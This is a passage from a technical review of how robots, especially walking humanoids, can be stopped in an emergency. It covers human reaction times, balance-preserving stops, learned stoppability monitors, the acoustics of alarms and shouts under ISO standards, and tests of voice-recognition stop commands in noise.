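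Fukaya (1993), in *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, measured the whole response. Volunteers touched a small robot arm and pressed a key when they felt it start. They took 0.39 seconds on average with a hand already on the key and 0.72 seconds with the hand away from it. When they were also reading and had to wait two or three minutes for the robot to move, they took 0.92 seconds. With the same 0.3-second system delay, the robot in the example would travel about 1.0 metre in the fastest of these cases and 1.8 metres in the slowest. These volunteers were sitting beside the key and knew the robot was going to move, so a worker who has to turn round and walk to a button will take longer.

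In a room about as noisy as an office, volunteers who had to rely on hearing failed to notice the robot arm start 30% of the time at 50 cm and 50% at 150 cm. The arm was small and quiet, but Fukaya expected factory noise to outweigh the extra sound of a larger robot.

Some responses are also much slower than the average. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) cites an earlier experiment in which the average response took 0.53 seconds, but a response two standard deviations slower took 1.42 seconds. Fukaya estimated that someone standing half a metre from a medium-sized industrial arm would have about 0.5 seconds to stop it if it ran out of control at full speed. Among people busy with another task, the average response time plus three standard deviations was 0.56 seconds for young people and 0.86 seconds for those aged 64 to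 75. Both times are longer than the estimated time available, though the experiment had only 13 participants.

In a pilot experiment, Helander and colleagues found that people noticed fast movements sooner, responding in about 0.25 seconds when an arm moved at 45 cm/s and 0.4 seconds at 15 cm/s. The faster arm still travelled further before it stopped, 10.9 cm compared with 6 cm. In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) also found that robots travelled further when people were doing a more demanding task, when the light was very dim, or when the movement began at the edge of their vision.

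In the 4.2-metre example, the person accounts for 2.5 of the 2.8 seconds, so instant electronics would save only 0.45 metres. With a light curtain or other sensor, nobody has to notice the robot and reach a button, which is why standards treat the emergency stop as secondary protection. The emergency stop is still useful for dangers that no sensor covers, such as clothing caught in a gripper, and for stopping a robot before it gets close to anyone. A voice command could save the walk to the button, but it takes time to say the word and for software to recognise it.

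### Why a walking robot cannot simply lose power

Machine-safety standards assume that a machine becomes safe when it loses energy. A walking humanoid does not, because it stays upright only while its software keeps correcting its balance. Ding and colleagues call this the *fail-passive gap*.

Braking harder may not help, because an abrupt halt can tip a two-legged robot over. The robot can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it generally has to finish the step first. The stopping time therefore depends on when in the stride someone presses the button, and the separation distance has to allow for the worst moment. The balance software must keep working while the robot stands still, so a failed sensor could still make it fall after it has stopped.

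The 1.76-metre separation distance covers a person walking up to the robot but not the robot toppling onto a person, because ISO 13855 excludes "gravity falls" (ISO, 2024).

### What the Siemens tests showed

When someone crosses the light curtain or presses the emergency stop at the Siemens cell, a fail-safe PLC sends the robot a message over PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers and checks safety messages so that ordinary Wi-Fi equipment can carry them. Software on the robot then commands the walking controller to bring the robot to a balanced stand. If the messages stop arriving, a watchdog triggers the same response. The cell has no contactors to cut the robot's power.

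The team broke the link by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its wired connection or stopping the PLC. They tried each method three times while the robot was moving. It came to a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time and never fell.

This is encouraging, but 12 successes are too few to show that falls are rare. If the trials were independent, a true fall rate as high as 22% would still be consistent with this result at 95% confidence. The team had planned 20 to 30 trials per scenario, or at least ten if resources were short. The team left false stops, tolerance of lost radio messages and stopping distances at different speeds for a later study.

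The researchers do not claim a performance level for the complete system. They argue that established methods can assess the light curtain, button and PLC, although they have not yet calculated a failure rate for the parts in this cell. The 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ figure is for the reference design, whose final step is a pair of contactors. On the G1, software on a computer without a safety rating receives the message, and a proprietary program then keeps the robot balanced. Neither program has a known rate of dangerous failure, so nobody can calculate a total for the chain.

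The stop category is also unclear. The team suggests that the controlled halt resembles category 1, but a robot that keeps balancing under power is closer to category 2, which the electrical standard does not allow for an emergency stop. The forthcoming ISO 25785-1 may settle how to treat these robots.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

If a humanoid can't stop safely from every position, it would help to know in advance when it can. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate this continuously. For a robot in state $x$, meaning its posture, movement and surroundings, the network estimates

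$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = \Pr(\text{the robot reaches a stable stand without falling or colliding} \mid x).$$

If the estimate falls too low, the robot can begin to stop before it enters a state from which it could no longer stop safely.

The team recorded a real G1 picking up an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it elsewhere and putting it down. They then simulated a stop from many of the recorded moments and labelled each moment safe or unsafe by the result. Unsafe moments clustered around picking up and putting down, when the upper body could hit something as the robot moved into its stopping pose. The monitor was therefore trained more on collisions during a stop than on falls in mid-stride.

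On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor identified 94.1% of unsafe moments but only 70.0% of safe ones, so a robot that obeyed it would often stop unnecessarily. These scores also depend on simulated stops, so they don't show how often the physical robot would have fallen or hit something. In simulation, increasing the friction reduced accuracy on unsafe moments from 88.8% to 74.7%, partly because the robot's feet gripped the floor and it tipped over them. A monitor that works on one factory floor may therefore need retesting on another.

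At the most cautious setting Sun and colleagues reported, the monitor caught 99.4% of unsafe moments in simulation and recognised 62.1% of safe ones. They argue that accuracy above 99% meets the requirements of SIL 2, a grade from a parallel safety scale. This argument is weak because, for machinery, that scale limits dangerous failures per hour, and that rate can't be calculated from a score on simulated moments. Three of the researchers also worked on the later Siemens study, which describes the monitor's output as a probability, not a certifiable guarantee.

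### Choosing how to fall

When a monitor warns that a stop will probably fail, the robot still has to act. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to choose between stopping upright and falling with its joints in a damping mode, which resists movement.

Their system continuously estimates the probability that the robot will reach a stable stand and calculates a danger score from the robot's height, tilt and speed, so it can decide at once when someone presses the button. The robot continues an upright stop only if the probability has been at least 0.95 and the danger score no higher than −0.3 for five readings in a row, which take a tenth of a second. Otherwise it lets itself fall.

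In simulation, the robot stopped successfully in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts that began from human movements it hadn't trained on. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds under 2 m/s, then dropped between 2 and 3 m/s. In a separate test on movements like those in its training, the system wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that ended in failure. This caution would also have made the robot fall in 9.7% of the cases where it could have stayed standing. On unfamiliar movements, combining the two estimates still led the system to approve 18.5% of the failing stops.

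The team also tried 150 stops on a real G1, using five movements of increasing difficulty. The robot failed in 28 of 30 attempts at the hardest movement and in 5 of 90 attempts at the three easiest. For the second hardest, the paper gives both a count of 1 failure in 30 and a failure rate of 50%, which cannot both be right. The researchers inferred falls from the system's own two estimates rather than recording the robot's posture, so the trials are not an independent check of those estimates. The system can judge whether the robot is likely to fall, but it has no map of the surroundings, so it cannot tell whether someone is standing where the robot will land.

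Neura plans for its humanoid to collapse onto itself after an unrecoverable fault, which could reduce the area in which it might hit someone. A robot that topples stiffly can reach about its own height from its feet, while one that folds up might stay close to where it stood. The company's description in Mint includes no test results, and folding may not work if the fault is a seized knee.

Another solution is to do without legs. Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, puts long arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics. Keeping this weight low keeps the robot upright, and co-founder Yuzhe Qin, quoted in Mint, says, "It will not fall." If the robot stays upright even with its arms extended and loaded, engineers can again use contactors to cut the motors' power and calculate a failure rate for the whole chain.

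A robot that loses power while lifting a box may drop it. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random points in a task and comparing its response with an approved plan. This could reveal hazards that a test on an empty-handed robot would miss.

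## Acoustic calculation: when noise hides a shout or an alarm

A voice command spares someone the walk to a button only if enough of the sound reaches the robot's microphone. That depends mainly on how loudly the person shouts, how far away the robot is and how much noise surrounds them. The same factors limit alarms, but alarms work better than voices because an engineer can choose their pitch.

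### How loud a voice is

Acousticians measure speech one metre in front of the mouth. The levels below, for a typical male speaker, come from ISO 9921, *Ergonomics — Assessment of speech communication* (2003), which Standards Malaysia's *Ergonomics* (2007) reprints in full. The standard has no level for a full shout, so the last row assumes 85 dB(A), 7 dB above a very loud voice. The other columns subtract 6 dB for each doubling of distance, or 14 dB at 5 metres.

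| Vocal effort | Level at 1 m, dB(A) | Level at 5 m, dB(A) | SNR at 5 m in 85 dB(A) of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60 | 46 | −39 dB |
| Raised | 66 | 52 | −33 dB |
| Loud | 72 | 58 | −27 dB |
| Very loud | 78 | 64 | −21 dB |
| Shout (assumed) | 85 | 71 | −14 dB |

People differ in how loudly they speak and shout. Hopkins, Graetzer and Seiffert (2026), in *Sound power of speech between 63 Hz and 20 kHz*, review two studies in which American and British volunteers repeated one sentence at vocal efforts from casual speech to shouting. The studies' averages agreed within 2 dB, but individuals varied with a standard deviation of 3 to 4 dB. If shouts average 85 dB(A), about one person in six would shout at less than 81 or 82 dB(A).

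The direction a worker faces also affects how much sound reaches the robot. Hopkins and colleagues recorded 12 people with 16 microphones around each person, and levels tended to be highest directly in front of the mouth. The robot receives less sound than the table suggests when a worker is facing away from it or when it has pinned the worker against a bench.

### A shout from five metres

Suppose a worker shouts at a robot 5 metres away in open space. The level at the robot is

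$$85 - 20\log_{10}(5) = 71 \text{ dB(A)}$$

In 85 dB(A) of noise, the SNR is 71 − 85 = −14 dB, so the noise has 25 times the power of the voice. A workplace this loud still meets the limit that NIOSH recommends for a full shift.

A human listener would struggle at this ratio of −14 dB. According to ISO 9921, people understand half of a set of test sentences at an SNR of about −4 to −6 dB, which is 8 to 10 dB higher. Acoustics Today (2019) reprints a 1974 curve from the US Environmental Protection Agency for normal speech at 1 metre, on which comprehension reaches zero in 75 dB(A) of noise. With a normal voice at 60 dB(A), that is an SNR of −15 dB. A single expected word is easier to catch than an unfamiliar sentence, and speech-recognition software makes different errors from people, which only tests can measure. Still, at −14 dB the software would have very little usable speech to recognise.

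ISO 9921 accepts the 6 dB rule indoors only up to about 2 metres, or up to 8 metres if the reverberation time (how long a sound takes to fall by 60 dB after its source stops) is under 2 seconds. Rooms with hard surfaces can easily exceed this limit. The standard's example of a waiting room with ceramic tiles and concrete walls has an early decay time, a closely related measure, of 2.4 seconds at 500 Hz. In such a room, reflections would make the shout arrive somewhat louder than 71 dB(A), but they would also blur its sounds together. With a reverberation time of 2 seconds, sound dies away at 30 dB per second, so the vowel in "stop" is only 6 dB weaker a fifth of a second later and can cover the "p".

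The robot adds noise of its own, and by the 6 dB rule that noise is much louder at a microphone fitted next to a fan or motor. A cooling fan that makes 60 dB(A) at 1 metre makes about 80 dB(A) at 10 centimetres, although the rule is only approximate so close to a source. In the 85 dB(A) workshop, this raises the total only to about 86. In a quiet room, the fan alone would leave the same shout 9 dB below the noise. Motors also tend to be louder when a robot moves fast or lifts something heavy, which is when people are more likely to need to stop it.

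People raise their voices in noise without meaning to, which acousticians call the *Lombard effect*. According to *Neural dynamics and acoustic adaptations during the Lombard effect*, it typically begins at about 43 dB of noise, and above 55 dB the voice rises by roughly 0.38 dB for each extra decibel, so it rises more slowly than the noise. If someone speaks at 60 dB(A) in 55 dB of noise, a rise in the noise to 85 dB adds only about 11 dB to the voice. The SNR at 1 metre is then 71 − 85 = −14 dB, the same as for a full shout from 5 metres, so a worker who says "stop" in what feels like a suitably raised voice could be hard to hear even from one step away.

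Moving the microphone closer to the worker helps more than shouting louder. A microphone clipped to the worker's collar, 25 centimetres from the mouth, would receive the shout at 97 dB(A), for an SNR of +12 dB in the same noise. The signal would then depend on a radio link to reach the robot.

### What ISO 7731 requires of an alarm

ISO's *Ergonomics — Danger signals for public and work areas* (2003), or ISO 7731, sets the requirements for alarms that are not speech. ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2022, so it is still current. The alarm must reach at least 65 dB(A) everywhere that people need to hear it, and it must also meet one of three margins:

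- its overall level is more than 15 dB above the noise, with both in dB(A);
- in at least one octave band, it is at least 10 dB above the masked threshold;
- in at least one third-octave band, it is 13 dB above the masked threshold.

An *octave band* is a range of pitch whose highest frequency is twice its lowest, and a third-octave band is a third of that range. Checking the overall margin takes only an ordinary sound-level meter. Checking the margin in octave or third-octave bands takes more measuring but can justify a quieter alarm.

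The alarm should not exceed 118 dB(A) anywhere that people are meant to hear it. Together with the overall margin, this sets a limit on the noise $N$:

$$N + 15 < 118, \quad \text{so} \quad N < 103 \text{ dB(A)}$$

When noise reaches 103 dB(A) or more, no alarm can exceed it by the required overall margin without also exceeding the maximum allowed level, though an alarm could still meet the requirement in a single frequency band. ISO recommends adding visual signals once the noise exceeds 100 dB(A). The 1986 edition set that threshold at 110 dB(A).

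The ceiling on the alarm's level causes problems even in noise well below 103 dB(A), because it applies at the position of the person nearest the horn, while the alarm must still meet the margin over the noise for the person farthest away. If the nearest person is 1 metre from the horn in open space, an alarm can meet the overall margin out to about 8 metres in 85 dB(A) of noise, but only out to 2.5 metres in 95 dB(A).

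A loud horn can also frighten people when the surroundings are quieter. According to the standard, this may happen if the sound level jumps by more than 30 dB in half a second. A horn set to 100 dB(A) for a busy hall would exceed that when the machines stop and the noise falls to 65 dB(A). Setting the level is especially hard for a mobile robot, because ISO requires a fresh review of the signal whenever the surrounding noise changes, which happens several times an hour for a robot that drives between a packing area and a press shop. One answer would be a horn that measures the noise and adjusts its level.

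The signal must also stand out from every other sound in the area and have only one meaning, which is harder to achieve when several robots sound alarms at the same time.

### A tone in a quiet part of the noise

Most machines do not make equal noise at every pitch, so an alarm can use a part of the range that they leave fairly quiet. ISO's *Danger signals for work places* (1986), the earlier edition of ISO 7731, gives a way to calculate how loud the alarm has to be. In the lowest octave band, the masked threshold equals the noise level. In every higher band it is

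$$T_n = \max(N_n,\; T_{n-1} - 7.5)$$

where $N_n$ is the noise in that band and $T_{n-1}$ is the threshold in the band below. The second term is there because low sounds mask higher ones. The method assumes that this effect weakens by 7.5 dB with each octave.

Take a workshop with a strong low rumble, at 88 dB in the 250 Hz band and falling to 60 dB at 4 kHz.

| Octave band | Noise | Masked threshold | Alarm needs | Shout from 5 m |
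|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 Hz | 88 dB | 88 dB | 98 dB | 74 dB |
| 500 Hz | 84 dB | 84 dB | 94 dB | 70 dB |
| 1 kHz | 76 dB | 76.5 dB | 86.5 dB | 64 dB |
| 2 kHz | 65 dB | 69 dB | 79 dB | 58 dB |
| 4 kHz | 60 dB | 61.5 dB | 71.5 dB | 52 dB |

At 1 kHz, masking from the lower-frequency band (84 − 7.5 = 76.5 dB) is slightly stronger than the noise in the 1 kHz band itself. At 2 kHz, the masking is 4 dB stronger than the noise in that band, so the threshold is 69 dB and a tone has to reach 79 dB.

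The five bands add up to about 84 dB(A), so the overall method would require a signal of about 99 dB(A). The 2 kHz tone meets the standard at only 80 dB(A), 4 dB below the total noise, and has roughly one seventy-fifth of the sound power of the 99 dB(A) signal.

A voice cannot do the same, as the last column shows. The values there are based on the spectrum of a normal male voice from ISO 9921, raised to 85 dB(A) and then reduced by 14 dB for distance. The shout is 9 to 14 dB below the masked threshold in every band. A real shout has relatively more energy at higher pitches, which would narrow the gap there, but a person cannot concentrate all their vocal energy in one octave.

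One of ISO's 1986 examples is an alarm that warns of an approaching shuttle conveyor. The alarm reaches 84 dB(A) beside a fan that makes 78 dB(A), so it is only 6 dB above the fan, well short of the 15 dB margin. It still passes because it is more than 10 dB above the masked threshold in one octave band.

This is the best case for audible warnings, and it depends on the noise having a quiet band. A hissing compressed-air line could fill the 2 kHz band and remove the advantage. The calculation also assumes that the listener has good hearing and wears no hearing protection.

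### Hearing loss and hearing protection

According to the table, a 4 kHz tone needs only 71.5 dB, but noise damages hearing first around that pitch, so the people who have worked longest in the noise could be the ones who miss it. The 1986 edition of ISO 7731 recommends frequencies from 300 to 3,000 Hz. It also requires enough energy below 1,500 Hz for people with hearing loss or hearing protectors, but gives no figure. If "enough" means meeting the 10 dB margin there too, the alarm in this workshop would need a second tone of 86.5 dB in the 1 kHz band. Together, the two tones would come to about 87 dB(A), which is 12 dB less than the overall method requires.

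Hearing loss is common enough that designers should expect it. *On the Use of Hearing Aid Algorithms in Industrial Noise* cites a finding that 43% of Canadian workers have been exposed to noise and 38% of those had some hearing loss. The 65 dB(A) minimum suits people with normal hearing or a mild loss. The 1986 edition requires a listening check for anyone with a moderate or severe loss, and without that check nobody should rely on the alarm.

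For the check, at least ten people from the area hear the alarm five times, without notice and at the noisiest time, and all of them must recognise it. This tests the actual room, horn and earplugs, which no calculation can. But the sample is small. Even 50 recognitions out of 50 would be consistent with people missing nearly 6% of alarms, and repeated trials with the same ten people provide less evidence than 50 independent trials.

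Hearing protectors reduce both the alarm and the noise, but by ISO's method they can still greatly raise the level an alarm needs, because they usually block high sounds better than low ones. Suppose a pair of earmuffs cuts 15 dB at 250 Hz, at least 20 dB in the next two bands and 35 dB at 2 kHz. The rumble reaches the ear at 73 dB, and three octaves higher it still masks anything below 73 − 22.5 = 50.5 dB. The tone therefore has to reach 60.5 dB under the earmuffs, or 95.5 dB outside them. That is 16.5 dB more than for bare ears, which cancels nearly all the advantage of choosing a quiet band.

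Measurements with people suggest that this calculation underestimates how well they can hear an alarm through hearing protectors, but that protectors make them less likely to react to it. Laroche, Giguère and colleagues, in *Detection and reaction thresholds for reverse alarms in noise*, tested vehicle reversing alarms. People wearing protectors could detect the alarms at levels up to 2.5 dB lower than with bare ears, probably because low sounds mask high ones less when both are quieter. A fixed 7.5 dB rule doesn't account for this effect. But the alarms had to be 5 to 10 dB louder before people wearing protectors reacted to them.

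Laroche and colleagues conclude that alarms are better set by overall dB(A) than by masked thresholds, because the type of noise has less effect on whether people react to an alarm than on whether they can hear it. This is a serious objection to the 79 dB tone, since workers might hear it clearly and carry on working. For people without hearing protection, they found that the ISO 9533 rule, which requires only that the alarm be louder than the noise, seemed adequate. With the protectors they tested, the alarm might need to be another 5 to 10 dB louder.

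The choice of method matters a lot in practice. Suppose a robot approaches at 1.5 m/s through the same workshop, sounding a 2 kHz horn that produces 100 dB(A) at 1 metre in open space.

| Basis for the required level | Level at the listener | Reached at | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 7731, octave band | 80 dB(A) | 10 m | 6.7 s |
| ISO 9533, bare ears | 84 dB(A) | 6.3 m | 4.2 s |
| ISO 9533 plus 5–10 dB, with protectors | 89–94 dB(A) | 3.5–2 m | 2.4–1.3 s |
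| ISO 7731, overall | 99 dB(A) | 1.1 m | 0.7 s |

Some people may hear the horn before the robot is a metre away, the distance in the last row, because ISO describes the overall margin as sufficient but not always necessary. The row for hearing protectors is probably the most useful guide here, because it comes from tests of when people react and many workers in 84 dB(A) of noise will be wearing them. Between 1.3 and 2.4 seconds is enough time to step aside, but not to finish a task or look in the wrong direction first.

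If the alarm is on the worker instead of the robot, the worker doesn't have to hear it from a distance, but still has to hear it over the noise. *On-Body Placement of Wearable Safety Promotion Devices Based on Wireless Communication*, a review of devices for construction workers, warns that an alarm loud enough to be heard over a building site might harm the wearer's hearing. In one study in the review, workers with earplugs had trouble hearing alarms carried in a belt pouch.

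### Locating the alarm

To get out of the way, a person has to know where the robot is. The brain works out a sound's direction mostly by comparing what the two ears hear. According to *Situational Awareness*, it relies on differences in arrival time for sounds below about 1,500 Hz and on differences in loudness for higher ones. People are poor at locating sounds between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz, so the 2 kHz tone that gets through the noise well is hard to locate.

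A broadband alarm, which hisses instead of beeping, is easier to locate than a tonal one. IRSST, a Quebec institute for research on occupational safety, reports that people also reacted to broadband alarms at levels a few decibels lower than tonal ones, with or without hearing protectors. A hiss spreads its energy over many frequency bands, so it benefits less from a band with little background noise, but it still seems the better choice for a moving robot.

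Hearing protectors make it much harder to tell where a sound is coming from. In *Impact of hearing protection devices on sound localization performance*, volunteers gave 77 correct answers out of 80 with bare ears, about 51 with passive earplugs and 32 with an active earmuff, which uses electronics to pass some sound through. *Effects of Active and Passive Hearing Protection Devices on Sound Source Localization* found that every device tested made people much worse at locating sounds, but only moderately worse at detecting tones and recognising speech.

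Much of the error came from confusing front and back, which is dangerous near a moving robot because a worker could step backwards into its path. The model of hearing protector also matters. Mlynski and Kozlowski (2019), in *Localization of Vehicle Back-Up Alarms by Users of Level-Dependent Hearing Protectors*, tested four earmuffs and one type of earplug in simulated forge noise and found differences between them. An employer who brings in mobile robots may therefore need to reconsider which protectors to issue.

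Some people take off their hearing protectors, but this is not a solution. According to *The effects of hearing protection devices on spatial awareness*, firefighters and soldiers report reduced awareness of their surroundings as a main reason for not wearing them. A robot that relies on its horn gives workers another reason to go without hearing protection.

None of the three margins in ISO 7731 covers whether people can tell where an alarm is coming from, so an alarm can fully meet the standard and still leave everyone in the room looking the wrong way.

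### What ISO 9921 requires of speech

ISO 7731 excludes shouts and loudspeaker announcements, which fall under ISO 9921. That standard rates how well listeners understand speech as "bad", "poor", "fair", "good" or "excellent". In warnings, simple sentences must rate at least "poor", and critical words, which would surely include "stop", must rate at least "fair". The speaker should not need more than a "loud" voice, which is 72 dB(A) at 1 metre.

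The simplest way to predict the rating is the *speech interference level* (SIL). It is the level of the speech at the listener minus the average noise in the four octave bands from 500 Hz to 4 kHz. A result of 10 dB or more is "fair", and anything under 3 dB is "bad". For the workshop above, the average noise is

$$\frac{84 + 76 + 65 + 60}{4} \approx 71 \text{ dB}$$

The standard also reduces the level of any voice above 75 dB(A), because shouting distorts speech. A shout of 85 dB(A) counts as 81 dB(A). At 5 metres this falls to 67 dB, so the SIL is 67 − 71 = −4 dB. That is 14 dB short of "fair", a gap much larger than the method's error of 2 or 3 dB.

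The same shout would be "fair" only within about 1 metre. A "loud" voice, the most the standard allows for, would have to come from about 35 centimetres away, where the worker could probably reach the stop button.

In noise above 75 dB(A), people who wear hearing protectors speak about 3 dB more quietly, and speech in a second language needs another 4 to 5 dB to be equally intelligible. Together, these two effects cut the usable distance by more than half. Even at a "fair" rating, listeners miss 7 to 20% of the words in a standard test, although they would do better with one familiar word they expected.

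ISO wrote these ratings for human listeners, so they cannot be used to certify a microphone and speech recogniser. They apply to a colleague who hears the shout and could press the button, and to a robot's spoken warnings. ISO (2014) covers spoken announcements by products, but only where the noise does not exceed 80 dB(A). ISO 9921 advises against synthetic speech because it was hard to understand in 2003. Synthetic voices are far clearer now, but noise can still mask them. Where speech would be unintelligible, ISO 9921 suggests a non-verbal alarm or a visual signal.

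## Tests of spoken and gestured stop commands

A shout from 5 metres away can reach a robot 14 dB quieter than the noise in a workshop that still meets the recommended limit. Researchers have mostly tested voice stops in much easier conditions, with the speaker close to the microphone or the noise much quieter than the voice. These tests still show how fast a voice stop can work and how quickly recognition gets worse as the noise rises.

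### How a robot recognises a spoken stop

Stopping a robot by voice takes four steps. A microphone picks up the sound, a speech detector checks whether it contains a voice, a recogniser identifies the words, and a controller stops the robot. Noise can interfere with each step.

An autonomous forklift that MIT developed for outdoor military depots is a good example, although it dates from 2010. *Spoken Command of Large Mobile Robots in Outdoor Environments*, by Chuangsuwanich, Cyphers and colleagues, describes the whole spoken-command system in detail.

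The forklift had a microphone array on each of its four sides. An array combines several microphones to favour sound from one direction. The team mounted them 2.4 metres above the ground, as far from the engine as possible, but the arrays still picked up wind, motors, beeping vehicles and other people's conversations. The forklift's body could also block a voice from the far side.

Other researchers have tried moving the microphone to get a cleaner signal. Hollmann and Hägele (2008), in *The use of voice control for industrial robots in noisy manufacturing environments*, proposed a throat microphone for workers in a loud joinery. It rejects background noise very well, but speech sounds different through it, so a recogniser built for ordinary microphones may need adapting. *Lend me an Ear* (2026) puts a microphone array on a robot arm, which moves it to where the speech is clearer. That could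 help with ordinary commands, but there is little time to move a microphone in an emergency.

The forklift's speech detector distinguished speech from noise by the regular harmonic structure of vowels and the rhythm of speech, about four syllables per second. Engines and beeps usually lack at least one of these. The team tested the detector on stop commands shouted by 23 people, with noise added digitally at signal-to-noise ratios from −5 to 15 dB. At the setting where it rejected speech as often as it accepted noise, both error rates averaged 3.6%, compared with 6.7% for another method. These rates are for short pieces of sound, not whole commands.

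A distant "stop" may reach the recogniser as little more than its vowel, because the parts of speech made without the vocal cords are often barely audible at a distance, and a megaphone removes some of the high frequencies in sounds like "s". To avoid cutting off the rest of the word, the forklift's software also passed on 320 ms of sound from before the detected speech and 640 ms from after it. If the recogniser waits for those last 640 ms, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels almost another metre.

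The forklift repeated each command through its loudspeakers and on an LED sign before carrying it out. The sign is useful in noise because a worker who can't hear the loudspeakers can read it to know whether to shout again.

A robot may not stop even when its software recognises the command. In *OpenZilo*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a smart ring that sends spoken and gestured commands to a wheeled, four-legged robot. Their software recognised 49 of 50 spoken stop commands, but the robot came to a standstill in only 48 cases.

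### The forklift's field test

The MIT team trained the recogniser mainly on shouted commands, including more than 3,600 stop commands from 18 people in an indoor hangar. The team then tested it on 130 minutes of audio from a working depot in Virginia, with construction noise and a public address system in the background. People shouted from several metres away or used a megaphone, in some cases from 30 metres.

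The recordings contained 19 commands at SNRs of 10 to 25 dB. The system understood 13, missed 2 and misunderstood 4. A success rate of 68% is poor for such favourable conditions, although with so few commands the true rate could be from about 43% to 87%. The commands also included orders to move pallets, and the paper doesn't count the stops separately, so the rate of missed stops can't be calculated from these figures.

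The improvement in false alarms was much larger. An earlier version ran speech recognisers continuously on overlapping two-second pieces of sound from every array. On the same recordings, it detected 425 commands that nobody had given, or 32.7 every ten minutes. The new version, which first checked for speech, reduced this to 11, or 0.8 every ten minutes, and recognised just as many real commands.

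All 11 remaining false alarms were stops. The researchers had allowed the single word "stop" because it is what people naturally say, although it is easy to confuse with other sounds. At the same rate, the forklift would make about 40 false stops in an eight-hour shift.

Chuangsuwanich and colleagues reply that most of the missed and misunderstood commands were not loud enough. People usually repeated them more loudly, and the forklift then recognised them, much as a human driver would. This is a reasonable defence for an order to move a pallet, but a worker who needs a robot to stop may already be shouting at full volume, and the delay matters. If the worker takes two seconds to realise that nothing has happened and shout again, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels another 3 metres.

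In one real emergency during a trial run, the forklift's software detected a team member shouting "stop stop stop" at a colleague who was holding the emergency-stop button nearby. This is encouraging because agitated speech can differ a lot from a calm test recording. But a robot that responds to every "stop" it detects will halt both in emergencies like this one and when a worker says "stop" to somebody else.

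### How recognition gets worse with noise

*The Talking Robot* (Li, Kamalahasan and colleagues, 2026) measures how noise affects Whisper-tiny, the smallest version of OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser. The tests used synthetic speech and counted character errors, the letters the software would have to add, remove or change to correct the text. *Assessing Traditional and Deep Learning Voice Recognition Models for Reliable Control* (Kolanur, Khyadad and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser trained for a cobot on two commands, "pick" and "place", also in synthetic voices.

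| SNR | Whisper-tiny: character errors | Cobot recogniser: wrong commands |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.1% | – |
| 20 dB | – | 7% |
| 10 dB | 5.4% | 11% |
| 5 dB | 7.6% | 16% |
| 0 dB | 35.8% | – |
| −5 dB | 64.5% | – |
| −10 dB | 89.2% | – |

Whisper-tiny works fairly well at signal-to-noise ratios down to 5 dB, then gets worse quickly. A shout from 5 metres away in an 85 dB(A) workshop would fall below the lowest ratio in the table.

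Whisper-tiny did especially badly on short messages. At 5 dB, its character error rate was 98.5% on five-character messages, compared with 5 to 7% on those of 100 characters or more. Li and colleagues attribute this to its bias towards natural phrases over short strings of robot commands. "Stop" has only four letters, so it may also be transcribed badly. However, the test messages included random characters, and a common English word would probably be transcribed more accurately. A larger model, or a detector trained only on the word "stop", might also be more accurate.

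The cobot result is less impressive than it looks, because guessing between two words would be right about half the time. The test shows how easily noise can hide a short consonant. Below 5 dB, noise hid the opening "p" of both words, and the recogniser confused them. Kolanur and colleagues left "stop", real factory noise and human voices for future work, so they did not measure how often the recogniser would miss a stop command.

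Better microphone processing can help a lot at close range. Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces*, used a four-channel microphone array and software that separates a voice from its background. With a person speaking about 1 metre away, the character error rate was 6.71% in quiet and 7.18% with loud simulated noise. These figures come from one speaker, and the paper doesn't give the noise level, so it is hard to predict how well the robot would recognise speech in a workshop.

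The team also demonstrated its robots in a busy pavilion at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. The robots recognised most conversational speech, but one sometimes missed people who spoke too quietly or turned to talk to the robot beside it. Its software selected the direction of the nearest person within 2 metres and didn't listen if nobody was that close. This suits conversation, but such a robot would miss a warning shouted from across the room.

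Li and colleagues developed a system for robots to send each other messages in sound. Because the messages didn't have to be human speech, a neural network could design sounds that can be decoded despite noise. At 0 dB, the system's character error rate was 8.3%, compared with 35.8% for Whisper-tiny. A worker could in theory carry a small device that makes such a sound, which would give a stop command the same advantage that an alarm has over a voice. The team didn't test this, and a worker carrying a device might be better off with a radio button.

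### Tests of a spoken stop

*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) reports one of the fastest voice stops, on a small robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. A large language model interprets requests such as "bring the cup up so I can drink", but the stop command bypasses it. A separate detector on a laptop listens continuously for "stop" and sends the command straight to the arm's controller, so a slow network or a model error can't delay it.

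The arm stopped on all 20 attempts. The median time from the end of the word to the arm's last movement was 210 ms. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel about 32 cm in that time. The tests took place in a laboratory, and the paper does not report the noise level or the number of false stops.

Twenty successes also leave a lot of room for missed stops. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting this to 5% gives

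$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of nearly 14%, or about one stop in seven. Showing a rate below 1% would take 299 successes in a row, and showing one below 0.1% would take 2,995. The remote stop that Fabian and colleagues built for a rescue robot worked reliably over 5,000 switching cycles. If none failed, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.06% for its failure rate. Researchers could test a voice stop as many times by playing recordings of many people through a loudspeaker.

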